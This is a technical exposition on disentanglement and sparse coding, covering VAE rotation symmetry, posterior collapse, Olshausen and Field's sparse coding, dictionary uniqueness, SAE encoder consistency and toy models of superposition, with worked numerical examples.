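The decoder of a VAE can undo a rotation of the code, as in a bottleneck autoencoder. A standard Gaussian prior fits the rotated codes equally well, because its density depends only on the distance from zero. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that neither the exact log-likelihood nor the ELBO changes under such a rotation, provided the encoder's noise can rotate with the code. The prior removes the freedom to stretch and shear that a bottleneck code has, but a rotation can still mix slant and stroke thickness.

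A different prior would not solve the problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove an impossibility theorem for every continuous prior with two or more independent latents. For each such prior, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of codes unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one. A second model can use these mixed latents and generate exactly the same data if its decoder first undoes the map. A method given only the data cannot distinguish the two models, so the code it learns must be entangled relative to at least one of them.

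For example, let two independent latents be uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each latent to the Gaussian value with the same percentile, rotate by 45 degrees, and convert back. The code (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale, (0.91, −0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.18) at the end. Over all codes, the new latents are again independent and uniform. Rotating the original latents directly would be detectable, because it would turn the square of possible codes onto its corner.

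The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, so a method could still succeed in practice, because it may have built-in preferences that happen to suit real data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models. They combined six VAE variants, including the β-VAE, with seven image data sets, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements of training. All the models had ten latents, and they were scored with six measures of disentanglement.

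On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO had no clear relationship with disentanglement, so they could not be used to identify the lucky runs.

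Using labelled data to choose settings did not solve the problem either. Locatello and colleagues selected the best-scoring settings and tried them again with a new seed. On the same data set and measure, these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure was also different, which is little better than chance. They also found no reliable evidence that disentangled codes allowed a classifier to learn from fewer examples. They call their data sets toy-like, and they did not search for the best settings of each method, so some method might still do better. But a good run among 50 seeds is of little use to someone who has no labels to identify it.

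### Why VAE latents are not arbitrary

Rolínek and colleagues explain the β-VAE's success on dSprites by the encoder's diagonal covariance, which makes the loss depend on how the code is rotated. Without this dependence, training should have produced a randomly rotated code. Because the noise in each latent is independent, the encoder can give some latents more precision than others, but it cannot give extra precision to an arbitrary combination of latents.

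They illustrate this with a linear decoder that turns two latents into three numbers:

(*x*, *y*) → (4*x* + *y*, −3*x* + *y*, 5*x* − *y*)

Noise in *x* has a much larger effect on the output than noise in *y*. If the noise variances are *σ*ₓ² and *σ*ᵧ², the expected squared error they cause is 50*σ*ₓ² + 3*σ*ᵧ², where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two directions. The noise-dependent part of the KL term is approximately fixed when the product of the two variances is fixed, so we can compare different variances with the same product, say 0.0001. Equal variances of 0.01 give an error of 0.53. Reducing the variance for *x* to 0.0024 and raising the variance for *y* to 0.041 lowers the error to 0.245.

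Suppose the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder is adjusted to match. The squared lengths of the decoder's directions become 30.5 and 22.5. Both latents now need almost the same precision, so moving precision from one to the other gains little, and the lowest possible error with the same budget is 0.52. The noiseless reconstructions stay the same, but the loss is higher. The best rotation is about 5 degrees from the original code, where the decoder's two directions are exactly perpendicular and the error is 0.23.

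Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of this for nonlinear decoders. In the best solution of a simplified training problem, small changes in different latents move the output in perpendicular directions, much like principal components. Their experiments support the explanation. On dSprites, a β-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33 out of 1, while a β-VAE with an unrestricted covariance scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On artificial data with two factors and a linear map to three dimensions, the three models scored 0.99, 0.71 and 0.71 respectively.

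The score also depends heavily on the measure. Higgins and colleagues reported 99.23% for the same kind of model on the same images, while the stricter measure gives 0.33. The stricter measure is based on how much more information one latent carries about a factor than any other latent does, so a code that uses both a sine and a cosine for rotation would score lower on it.

This reply to the rotation argument explains why VAE latents have preferred axes, but they are the axes PCA would find. They separate directions by how strongly each affects the output, which need not correspond to anything a person would name. If two perpendicular decoder directions have the same length, every rotation of them gives the same loss, and the axes are again undetermined. The explanation also fits the findings of Locatello and colleagues, because the diagonal covariance is one of the built-in preferences their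 theorem allows, and it leads to good scores only when the factors in the data happen to match it.

### Recent results on identifiability

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, clarify what the data can determine by separating two properties. A code is statistically identifiable if repeated training yields the same code up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if the code matches the process that generated the data. They prove that the codes of a broad class of models, including plain autoencoders, are nearly statistically identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error that depends on how much the decoder distorts distances.

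To remove the remaining rotation, Nelson and colleagues apply independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are statistically independent and non-Gaussian. They report that a plain autoencoder followed by ICA achieves state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because recovering the true factors still requires an assumption about how the data arose. But it suggests that the VAE's prior may hinder disentanglement. If the codes followed a standard Gaussian, as the KL term encourages, every rotation of them would also have independent Gaussian components, and ICA would have no basis for choosing one.

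Other 2026 results also identify the latents only up to a rotation or a broader class of maps. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) covers VAE-type models of binary data with a learned prior. As the number of binary outputs grows, the data determine the decoder up to a rotation of the latents. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) relies on a weaker guarantee, which determines the code only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. That is enough for its purpose, which depends on relative positions in the code, but the paper notes that it does not give the individual latents a meaning.

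### Surplus latents and posterior collapse

Some of the latents added to a VAE may go unused, so a wider VAE doesn't necessarily give an interpretability researcher more features. A latent adds nothing to the KL term only if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every input. Unless using the latent improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term, training returns it to this state, and the decoder's output no longer depends on it. This is called posterior collapse. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) uses the term when any subset of the latents matches the prior. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) reserves it for the collapse of all latents and calls the partial case a polarised regime, with active and passive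 latents.

If the decoder is linear, we can calculate which latents survive. Suppose the data have variance *λ* along some principal component, and the decoder assumes noise variance *s*². A latent with weight *w* on this component gives the model a total variance of *w*² + *s*² there. The best fit is *w*² = *λ* − *s*² if *λ* is larger than *s*². If *λ* is smaller, the assumed noise variance already exceeds the data's variance, so the best weight is zero and the latent collapses.

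If *s*² is 2 in the earlier example, where the data has variances 9, 4 and 1, one latent encodes the first component with an average KL term of ½ ln(9/2), or 0.75 nats. Another encodes the second component with 0.35 nats, and the third component is not encoded. The result is the same whether the VAE has 3 latents or 300. Multiplying the KL term by *β* has the same effect on the weights as multiplying *s*² by *β*. With *β* = 4, the threshold rises from 2 to 8, and only the component with variance 9 is still encoded. This is a simple version of the loss of detail that Higgins and colleagues observed.

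Researchers have disagreed about the cause of collapse. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) reports that early work attributed it to the ELBO being only an approximation to the log-likelihood. Lucas and colleagues show that in the linear case the ELBO adds no false optima to those of the exact likelihood, so collapse can occur without any approximation. Because linear models have limited capacity and can still collapse, an overly powerful decoder is not a necessary cause. One proposed remedy was to let the network learn the decoder's noise variance, since too large a value makes useful latents collapse. In experiments by Rolínek and colleagues, the ordinary VAE "vastly overprunes" on artificial data with only two factors, which made its scores meaningless. Collapse is harmless for latents that the model does not need, but training does not guarantee that only those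 latents will collapse.

For a VAE with a linear decoder, a standard Gaussian prior and a diagonal encoder, no amount of extra width produces an overcomplete dictionary. Write the decoder's directions as the columns of a matrix *V*. The true posterior over codes is Gaussian with covariance (*I* + *V*ᵀ*V*/*s*²)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. An encoder with diagonal covariance can match it only if *V*ᵀ*V* is also diagonal, which means that all the directions are perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can reach the highest likelihood, and Lucas and colleagues show that the best linear VAE recovers the principal components. But a space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* perpendicular directions of non-zero length, so any further latents have to collapse.

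This result holds even if the data are sparse combinations of many more than *d* features, because a linear Gaussian model's likelihood depends on the data only through their means and covariances, which do not determine the number of features. A linear-decoder VAE as wide as the largest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained would use at most 512 of its 131,072 latents at its optimum.

With a nonlinear decoder this counting argument no longer holds, and passive latents may not be entirely empty. Clapham and colleagues found that simple classifiers were slightly but consistently more accurate when they also used the passive latents, after rescaling. They also describe mixed latents, which are active for some inputs and match the prior for others. A mixed latent could encode a property that is usually absent, such as the topic of postal reform in a speech, while adding almost nothing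 to the KL penalty when the property is missing. The standard Gaussian prior does little to encourage this, because its density at exactly zero is almost the same as at nearby values.

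## Olshausen and Field's overcomplete sparse coding of natural images

Sparse coding, unlike the Gaussian prior of a standard VAE, favours codes with most latents at or near zero, so a few entries from a long list describe each input. The method comes from neuroscience. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the mammalian primary visual cortex, each respond to an edge or bar at one position, orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether a code for natural images would acquire these properties if it only had to be accurate and sparse. Their model has a linear decoder, like an interpretability SAE, but no encoder network.

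### The cost of a code

The input *x* is a small patch of a photograph, written as a list of pixel values. The reconstruction *r* is again a weighted sum of learned directions *dᵢ*, each of which is itself a small image. Training minimises

‖*x* − *r*‖² + *λ* Σ *S*(*zᵢ*/*σ*)

where *σ* is a fixed scale, *λ* sets the importance of sparsity, and *S* is the cost of a single latent. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of *S*, namely |*z*|, log(1 + *z*²) and −e^(−*z*²), with similar results. All three favour a code with a few large values over one with many moderate values and the same sum of squares.

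The main experiment used the penalty log(1 + *z*²), whose slope, 2*z*/(1 + *z*²), is 1 at *z* = 1 but only about 0.2 at *z* = 10. The penalty therefore hardly affects a large latent, but it shrinks a moderate one unless it is needed for the reconstruction. Because the slope is zero at *z* = 0, the penalty makes most latents very small but not exactly zero. An absolute-value penalty does produce exact zeros because it has a corner at zero.

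### Alternating between codes and directions

Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the directions fixed and finds the best code for each patch. Each latent changes at the rate

*dᵢ* · (*x* − *r*) − (*λ*/*σ*) *S*′(*zᵢ*/*σ*)

until the code settles, if we absorb a factor of 2 into *λ*. The first term measures how well direction *i* matches the part of the patch that the current reconstruction leaves out. If another latent already accounts for an edge, little of the edge remains in *x* − *r*, and a second latent with a similar direction gets no support from it. The second term pulls the latent towards zero.

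The other step holds the codes fixed and changes each direction by

Δ*dᵢ* = *η*⟨*zᵢ*(*x* − *r*)⟩

where *η* is the learning rate and the brackets denote an average over patches. Suppose a dictionary has the single direction (1, 0), the input is (4, 1) and the latent is 4. The reconstruction is (4, 0) and the remaining error is (0, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, the direction becomes (1, 0.04), which points slightly more towards the input.

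Halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths of the directions during training so that every latent kept the same variance. SAEs need a similar restriction.

### The dictionary for natural images

Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Gradual changes in brightness across an image account for most of the variance in such photographs and would have dominated the squared error, so they filtered the images to give different spatial frequencies more equal weight. They also suppressed the very highest frequencies. They trained 192 directions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, starting from random values and updating after every 100 patches. The dictionary was stable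 after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

Most of the learned directions looked like short edges or bars, each with one orientation and confined to one part of the patch. Together they covered different positions, orientations and scales. Only the low-frequency directions extended across the patch. On average, each direction covered a frequency range of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and had a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2. Accuracy and sparsity are therefore enough to produce directions that approximately resemble simple cells, though the brain may use a different method.

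The squared reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Training reduced the average entropy of a latent from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised its kurtosis from 7 to 20. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large. The latents already had a kurtosis of 7 when the dictionary was just random directions, because searching for a sparse code makes the latents somewhat sparse whatever the dictionary contains. Sparse activity alone is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary matches the structure of the data.

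PCA gives very different directions. On 8 × 8 pixel patches, its components spread over the whole patch, and most were unlike the preferred stimulus of any known cortical cell. Olshausen and Field obtained components that looked the same after randomising the phases of the images' spatial frequencies, which destroys edges. This is because PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not depend on how the frequencies line up to form an edge.

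### Why use more directions than dimensions

The 1996 dictionary had 192 directions for 256 pixels, an expansion factor of 0.75. But the patches have fewer meaningful dimensions than pixels, because the filter removed most of the high frequencies. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field therefore call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The filter used in 1996 strongly weakens frequencies above 200 cycles per picture, and about 48% of the frequencies in a 512 × 512 image lie below this limit. As a rough estimate, each patch then has about 120 effective dimensions, so 192 directions would be about 1.6 times overcomplete, far less than the expansion factor of 256 in the largest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained.

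One reason to use more directions is that each input can then have a shorter description. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give the example of signals that mix waves with isolated spikes. Suppose a recording of 100 samples consists of one wave and one spike. Representing it with a dictionary of 100 single-sample spikes takes about 100 active entries, because the wave affects almost every sample. Using a dictionary of 100 waves also takes about 100, because a spike contains every frequency. Combining the two dictionaries gives 200 directions in 100 dimensions, and representing the recording then takes only two active entries.

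Olshausen and Field similarly conjectured that each photograph could be described by a few items from a large set. Overlapping directions need not make the code less sparse, because the sparsity penalty favours whichever of them describes the patch best. The 1997 paper also gives a biological reason for allowing overlap. When directions overlap, the activity of one latent depends on how well the others fit the same patch, so its response is no longer a purely linear function of the pixels. This dependence could explain the weak departures from linearity recorded in simple cells.

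### How sparsity breaks the rotation symmetry

In the earlier example, rotating the digit code (4, 0) by 45 degrees to (2.83, −2.83) didn't change the reconstruction, but it does increase the sparsity penalty. With *λ* and *σ* equal to 1, the sum of log(1 + *z*²) rises from 2.83 to 4.39. The sum of absolute values rises from 4 to 5.66.

The effect is larger in wide codes. If a code has 1,000 latents, with five equal to 1 and the rest zero, a random rotation makes practically every latent non-zero and raises the sum of absolute values about elevenfold, from 5 to 56.

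The sparsity penalty selects meaningful axes only if the properties are usually absent. Suppose two independent properties each contribute a value of 4 when present, along perpendicular directions. If each is present in 10% of inputs, the average penalty with log(1 + *z*²) is 0.57 for a code that keeps them separate and 0.83 for one rotated by 45 degrees. If each is present in 90% of inputs, most inputs have the code (4, 4), which rotates to (5.66, 0). The average penalty is then 5.10 for the separate code and 3.62 for the rotated one, so the penalty favours mixing the properties. A constant offset in the decoder would help, because the code could then record the rare absences instead.

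Olshausen and Field built two artificial data sets that show how sparse coding differs from PCA. In one, each image was a sum of single pixels whose values were independent and usually close to zero. In the other, the components were gratings (striped patterns covering the whole patch). If the components are perpendicular and equally strong, the pixels have the same variance and no correlations in both data sets, so PCA cannot distinguish the data sets or prefer any axes. Sparse coding recovered pixels from the first and gratings from the second. It also recovered overlapping components from a third data set, which PCA cannot do because its components must be perpendicular.

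The penalty also corresponds to a prior. Olshausen and Field point out that log(1 + *z*²) is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Cauchy distribution, which has a narrow peak and heavy tails. A Gaussian prior would give a penalty proportional to *z*², which has the rotation symmetry of a standard VAE. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues also covers the Cauchy prior, but the alternative models in its proof need a decoder that can undo a nonlinear mixing of the latents. A linear decoder, which outputs a weighted sum of fixed directions, cannot do this in general, so combining it with a non-Gaussian prior excludes most of the alternatives.

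### When an overcomplete code is unique

An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many exact codes for an input, and the sparsest may be unique. In the earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the input (4, 4) has only one exact code with a single active latent, (0, 0, 4). The input (4, 2) has three sparsest exact codes, (4, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (0, −2, 4), each with two active latents, so sparsity doesn't determine which to use.

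Bruckstein and colleagues explain the difference with the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent directions in the dictionary. If two different codes reconstruct the same input, subtracting one from the other gives a code that reconstructs zero. The directions this code uses are linearly dependent, so it has at least as many active latents as the spark. It also has at most *k* + *l*, where *k* and *l* are the numbers of active latents in the two original codes. If *k* is less than half the spark, *l* must therefore be more than half, so the first code is sparser than every alternative. In the example, any two directions are independent and the spark is 3, so only codes with one active latent are guaranteed to be the sparsest.

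Finding the spark of a large dictionary means searching through combinations of directions, which is impractical. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied the sparsest codes in general dictionaries, and the condition that Bruckstein and colleagues credit to them needs only the overlaps between pairs. Scale every direction to length 1, and let the coherence *μ* be the largest absolute dot product between two different directions. An exact code with *k* active latents is the unique sparsest one if

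*k* < ½(1 + 1/*μ*)

For *μ* = 0.1, the right-hand side is ½(1 + 10) = 5.5, so the guarantee covers codes with at most 5 active latents. The joint dictionary of 100 spikes and 100 waves has exactly this coherence if the waves are complex Fourier waves.

The formula comes from a short argument. Suppose *p* directions cancel in a weighted sum, and let *v* be the largest weight. The other *p* − 1 directions must together cancel the one with weight *v*. Each overlaps with it by at most *μ* and has a weight of at most *v*, so together they can cancel at most (*p* − 1)*μv*. This must be at least *v*, so *p* is at least 1 + 1/*μ*. With *μ* = 0.1, cancellation takes at least 11 directions. Two different codes with 5 active latents each use at most 10 directions between them, so they cannot reconstruct the same input.

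Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. However, Bruckstein and colleagues prove that two practical methods find this code under the same coherence condition that makes it unique. Basis pursuit minimises the sum of the latents' absolute values instead of the number of active latents. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) adds one direction at a time, choosing the one that best matches the remaining error and then refitting all the weights.

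For example, the directions could be (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the input (5, 0, 3), which is five times the first direction plus three times the third. The dot products are 5, 4 and 3. OMP picks the first direction and subtracts its contribution, leaving (0, 0, 3). The second direction now has a dot product of 0 and the third still has 3, so OMP picks the third, which gives the exact code. Choosing the two directions with the largest initial dot products would have selected the first and second.

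The coherence condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary with *m* directions in *d* dimensions:

*μ* ≥ √((*m* − *d*)/(*d*(*m* − 1)))

For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions this is about 0.033, so even an ideal dictionary would have a guarantee for at most 15 active latents. A dictionary of random directions has higher coherence and so a weaker guarantee. But the random dictionary's spark is almost certainly 769, which makes exact codes with up to 384 active latents unique. The coherence guarantee is much weaker because it has to cover the worst case, in which all the small overlaps add up in the same direction.

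These results apply only to exact reconstructions. Usually no small set of directions can reproduce a real input exactly, and a slight change in the input can then switch the sparsest approximation to a different set of latents. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) show that recovery can be stable despite noise if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

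### Learning the dictionary

When the dictionary is also unknown, data can determine it at best up to the order, sign and length of its directions, and only if the data contain enough different combinations of features. If two features always occur together in equal strength, the sum of their directions explains the data as well as the two separate directions. If they always occur together but in varying strengths, the data determine the plane that contains both directions but may not determine the directions themselves.

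Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn these requirements into a theorem about SAEs. They ask whether two training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, which is statistical rather than structural identifiability. Their theorem guarantees this if the reconstruction error is low, the active latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, and the dictionary approximately preserves the length of codes:

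(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

For two directions of length 1 with an overlap of 0.1, the smallest possible *δ* is 0.1. The classical version of this condition, the restricted isometry property, covers every combination of up to a given number of directions, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the latents active in either of two codes that occur in the data. This makes the condition measurable, but the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the data.

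They also prove that a stable dictionary does not ensure stable codes. Two training runs could learn the same three directions, but for the input (4, 2) above, one encoder could return (4, 2, 0) and the other (2, 0, 2). Comparing the directions would suggest perfect agreement, but a person reading the codes would get two different lists of what the input contains.

The theorem assumes low error but does not guarantee that training will reach it. With a fixed dictionary and an absolute-value penalty, every local minimum in the search for codes is also a global minimum, but the joint search for codes and dictionary can have worse local minima. Olshausen and Field recovered the components of their artificial data from random starting directions, which is encouraging, though the problems were small.

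### One-pass encoders

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that applied sparse coding to representations of language before researchers used SAEs for this. In one of them, Murphy and colleagues derived non-negative sparse codes from word vectors and tested whether people could recognise a meaning in individual entries. Precision was 92% for the sparse codes and 46% for a code from singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. Although the sparse codes were easier to interpret, the two kinds of code were about equally good at predicting human behaviour and brain activity.

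Sparse coding solves a new minimisation problem for every input. Nelson and colleagues note that traditional dictionary learning does not scale to the millions or billions of activations used to interpret language models. An SAE instead trains an encoder that computes the code in one pass. This is called amortised inference, because the effort of training the encoder is spread over all later inputs. The resulting loss of quality, compared with the best code for each input, is called the amortisation gap.

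The iterative method ISTA shows what the single pass leaves out. *Towards understanding residual and dilated dense neural networks via convolutional sparse coding* gives its update, which we can write as

*z* ← shrink(*z* + *D*ᵀ(*x* − *Dz*)/*L*)

Here *L* is a constant that keeps the steps small enough, and "shrink" moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the code starts at zero, the first step is shrink(*D*ᵀ*x*/*L*), a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function. A typical SAE encoder has the same form, with learned weights.

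In the OMP example, with *L* = 2 and a shrinkage of 0.1 per step, the first step gives (2.4, 1.9, 1.4). The second latent is active although the input does not contain its direction. Further steps subtract what the first latent accounts for, and the code converges to (4.8, 0, 2.8). The correct two latents are then active, but their values are slightly too small. An encoder with different weights could get this example right in one pass by inverting the dictionary, because the dictionary has only three directions in three dimensions.

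An overcomplete dictionary has no such inverse, so a one-pass encoder with a rectifier must make some mistakes. With the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sparsest codes of (8, 0), (0, 8) and (4, 4) each use one latent, and the third latent should be active only for (4, 4). Before the rectifier, the encoder computes each latent's value as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. Since (4, 4) lies halfway between the other two inputs, its value for the third latent is the average of theirs. If the third latent is inactive for both of those inputs, their values are at most zero, and so is the value for (4, 4). No choice of weights avoids this error, whereas an iterative method finds all three codes. Keeping only the largest value instead of using a rectifier would solve this small example, because a latent with a positive value would still be inactive if another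 latent's value were larger.

Nelson and colleagues measured the effect in SAEs whose latents do compete. Each SAE had 4,096 latents for inputs of 768 dimensions and kept the 40 largest values. They trained several copies of each SAE from different random seeds, matched their dictionaries, and compared the sets of active latents. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of latents in both sets by the number in either set, so two sets of 40 that share 27 latents score about 0.5. They also ran OMP on the same dictionaries. They used both synthetic inputs, which were combinations of 4,096 random directions, and real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

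| Data | SAE | Squared error | Agreement, SAE encoder | Agreement, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Positive latents only | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | Positive and negative latents | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic | The same, with length-preservation penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | The same, with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | Positive latents only | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
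| Pythia-160M | Positive and negative latents | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | The same, with length-preservation penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | The same, with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

With the same dictionaries, OMP found far more consistent codes on the synthetic data than the encoder did, and an encoder with five ISTA-style steps almost eliminated both the disagreement and the error. The poor result for positive latents is less informative, because the synthetic features were negative half the time, and an SAE with only positive latents needs additional latents to represent negative values.

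The language model's activations gave a different result. The five-step encoder again reduced the error, from 0.179 to 0.148, but both its codes and its dictionaries agreed less between runs. OMP was also less consistent than the SAEs' own encoders. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle for the five-step encoder is optimisation, since it has enough capacity to reconstruct well. Alternatively, the activations may not be exact combinations of 40 directions from a fixed dictionary, in which case a more thorough search could find several codes of similar quality. Under either explanation, a better encoder would improve reconstruction but would not settle which features the language model represents.

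## A toy network that stores five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. The networks are bottleneck autoencoders, and under some conditions they learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. If language models do the same, the activation an SAE receives is already a compressed code, and separating its features requires a wider code.

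### The model and its data

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

where *h* has fewer entries than *x*, and *b* is a list of biases. The matrix *W* has one column *wᵢ* for each feature, so *h* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To read feature *i* back, the network takes the dot product of *wᵢ* and *h*, adds the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero.

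Elhage and colleagues think of *x* as the neurons of an imaginary larger network in which every neuron stands for one feature. The shorter vector *h* plays the part of the activation in a real network, which is all that a researcher can observe. Training minimises the weighted squared error

Σ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)²

summed over the training examples. The importance *Iᵢ* stands for how much a real network would gain from knowing feature *i*.

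### Dense and sparse features

The first experiments used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A linear version of the network, without the rectifier, always kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15, much as PCA does, however rare the features were. The network with the rectifier did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more than five, at first by storing the less important ones in pairs with opposite directions. As they became rarer still, it used other arrangements, and even the most important features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

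A linear network gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions. When two directions overlap, each feature leaks into the other's output, and this interference adds more error than representing the additional feature removes. The rectifier can make additional features worth representing because it removes negative interference. It also makes the decoder nonlinear, so Bourlard and Kamp's theorem that an autoencoder with a linear decoder cannot beat PCA does not apply. The toy network's encoder is still linear, whereas a typical SAE has a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder.

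Rarity matters because interference does the most damage when several features are active together. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two dimensions for five features of different importance. The last column below is calculated from the probabilities.

| How often each feature is zero | What the network learns | Non-empty inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|---|
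| Never | The two most important features at right angles, the rest dropped | 100% |
| 80% of inputs | The four most important features in two opposite pairs | 39% |
| 90% of inputs | All five features in a pentagon | 20% |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works out the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. If the network gives them the directions 1 and −1, then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). Both outputs are correct unless the two features are active together. Then the features cancel and both outputs are 0, for a squared error of 2, so the average error is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and always returning zero for the other has an average error of *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below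 ½. For features present in 10% of inputs, it reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

A linear decoder can explain only half of each feature's variance from the same shared dimension, however rare the features are. A researcher who tests an activation with a linear readout could therefore conclude that a feature is poorly represented, even though a rectifier would recover it almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how rare both features were and how important the second one was. Depending on these settings, the networks left out the second feature, stored it in superposition with the first, or used the dimension for it alone. The shifts between these outcomes were abrupt. Several outside groups, including researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, replicated the basic results.

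### The pentagon, worked through

Suppose five directions of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbouring directions is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° = −0.809. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the activation *h* is *w*₁. Its dot products with the five directions are

(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

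The rectifier sets the two negative values to zero but would leave the neighbours at 0.309 each. A bias of −0.309 brings these to zero too, but also reduces the correct output to 0.691. The table shows the results for other combinations.

| Active features (value 1) | Activation *h* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *w*₁ | (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2, neighbours | 1.618 times the direction halfway between them | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
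| 1 and 3, not neighbours | 0.618 times *w*₂ | (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0) |
| All five | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

When features 1 and 3 are active, the network outputs feature 2 instead. A better decoder would not help, because *h* is exactly the activation that feature 2 would produce on its own with a value of 0.618. When all five features are active, *h* is the same as for an input with no active features.

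Neighbouring features are reconstructed more accurately when active together because their interference is positive and cancels the bias. The bias also erases any feature that is active alone with a value below 0.309. Making the directions 1.2 units long and the bias −0.447 would restore the output for a lone feature to 1, but weak features would still be erased. Training produces a compromise with a slightly negative bias, longer directions and some remaining interference.

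Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon by training on five equally important features, each active in 5% of inputs. At that rate, 90% of the non-empty inputs have only one active feature, so the failures in the table are rare.

To measure how much room each feature gets, they divide the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all directions, including itself:

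*Dᵢ* = ‖*wᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ(*ŵᵢ* · *wⱼ*)²

Here *ŵᵢ* is *wᵢ* scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, each feature gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = ⅖ of a dimension. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at such fractions, including ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ¾ for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues found this geometry "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly specific to their model.

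### How a wide code undoes the compression

Suppose a researcher can record *h* for many inputs but doesn't know *W*, and wants a code whose latents correspond to the five features. Two latents cannot do this, whichever axes they use. Any axis in the plane is perpendicular to at most one of the five directions, so a latent that measures position along it changes with at least four features. If the features are equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes.

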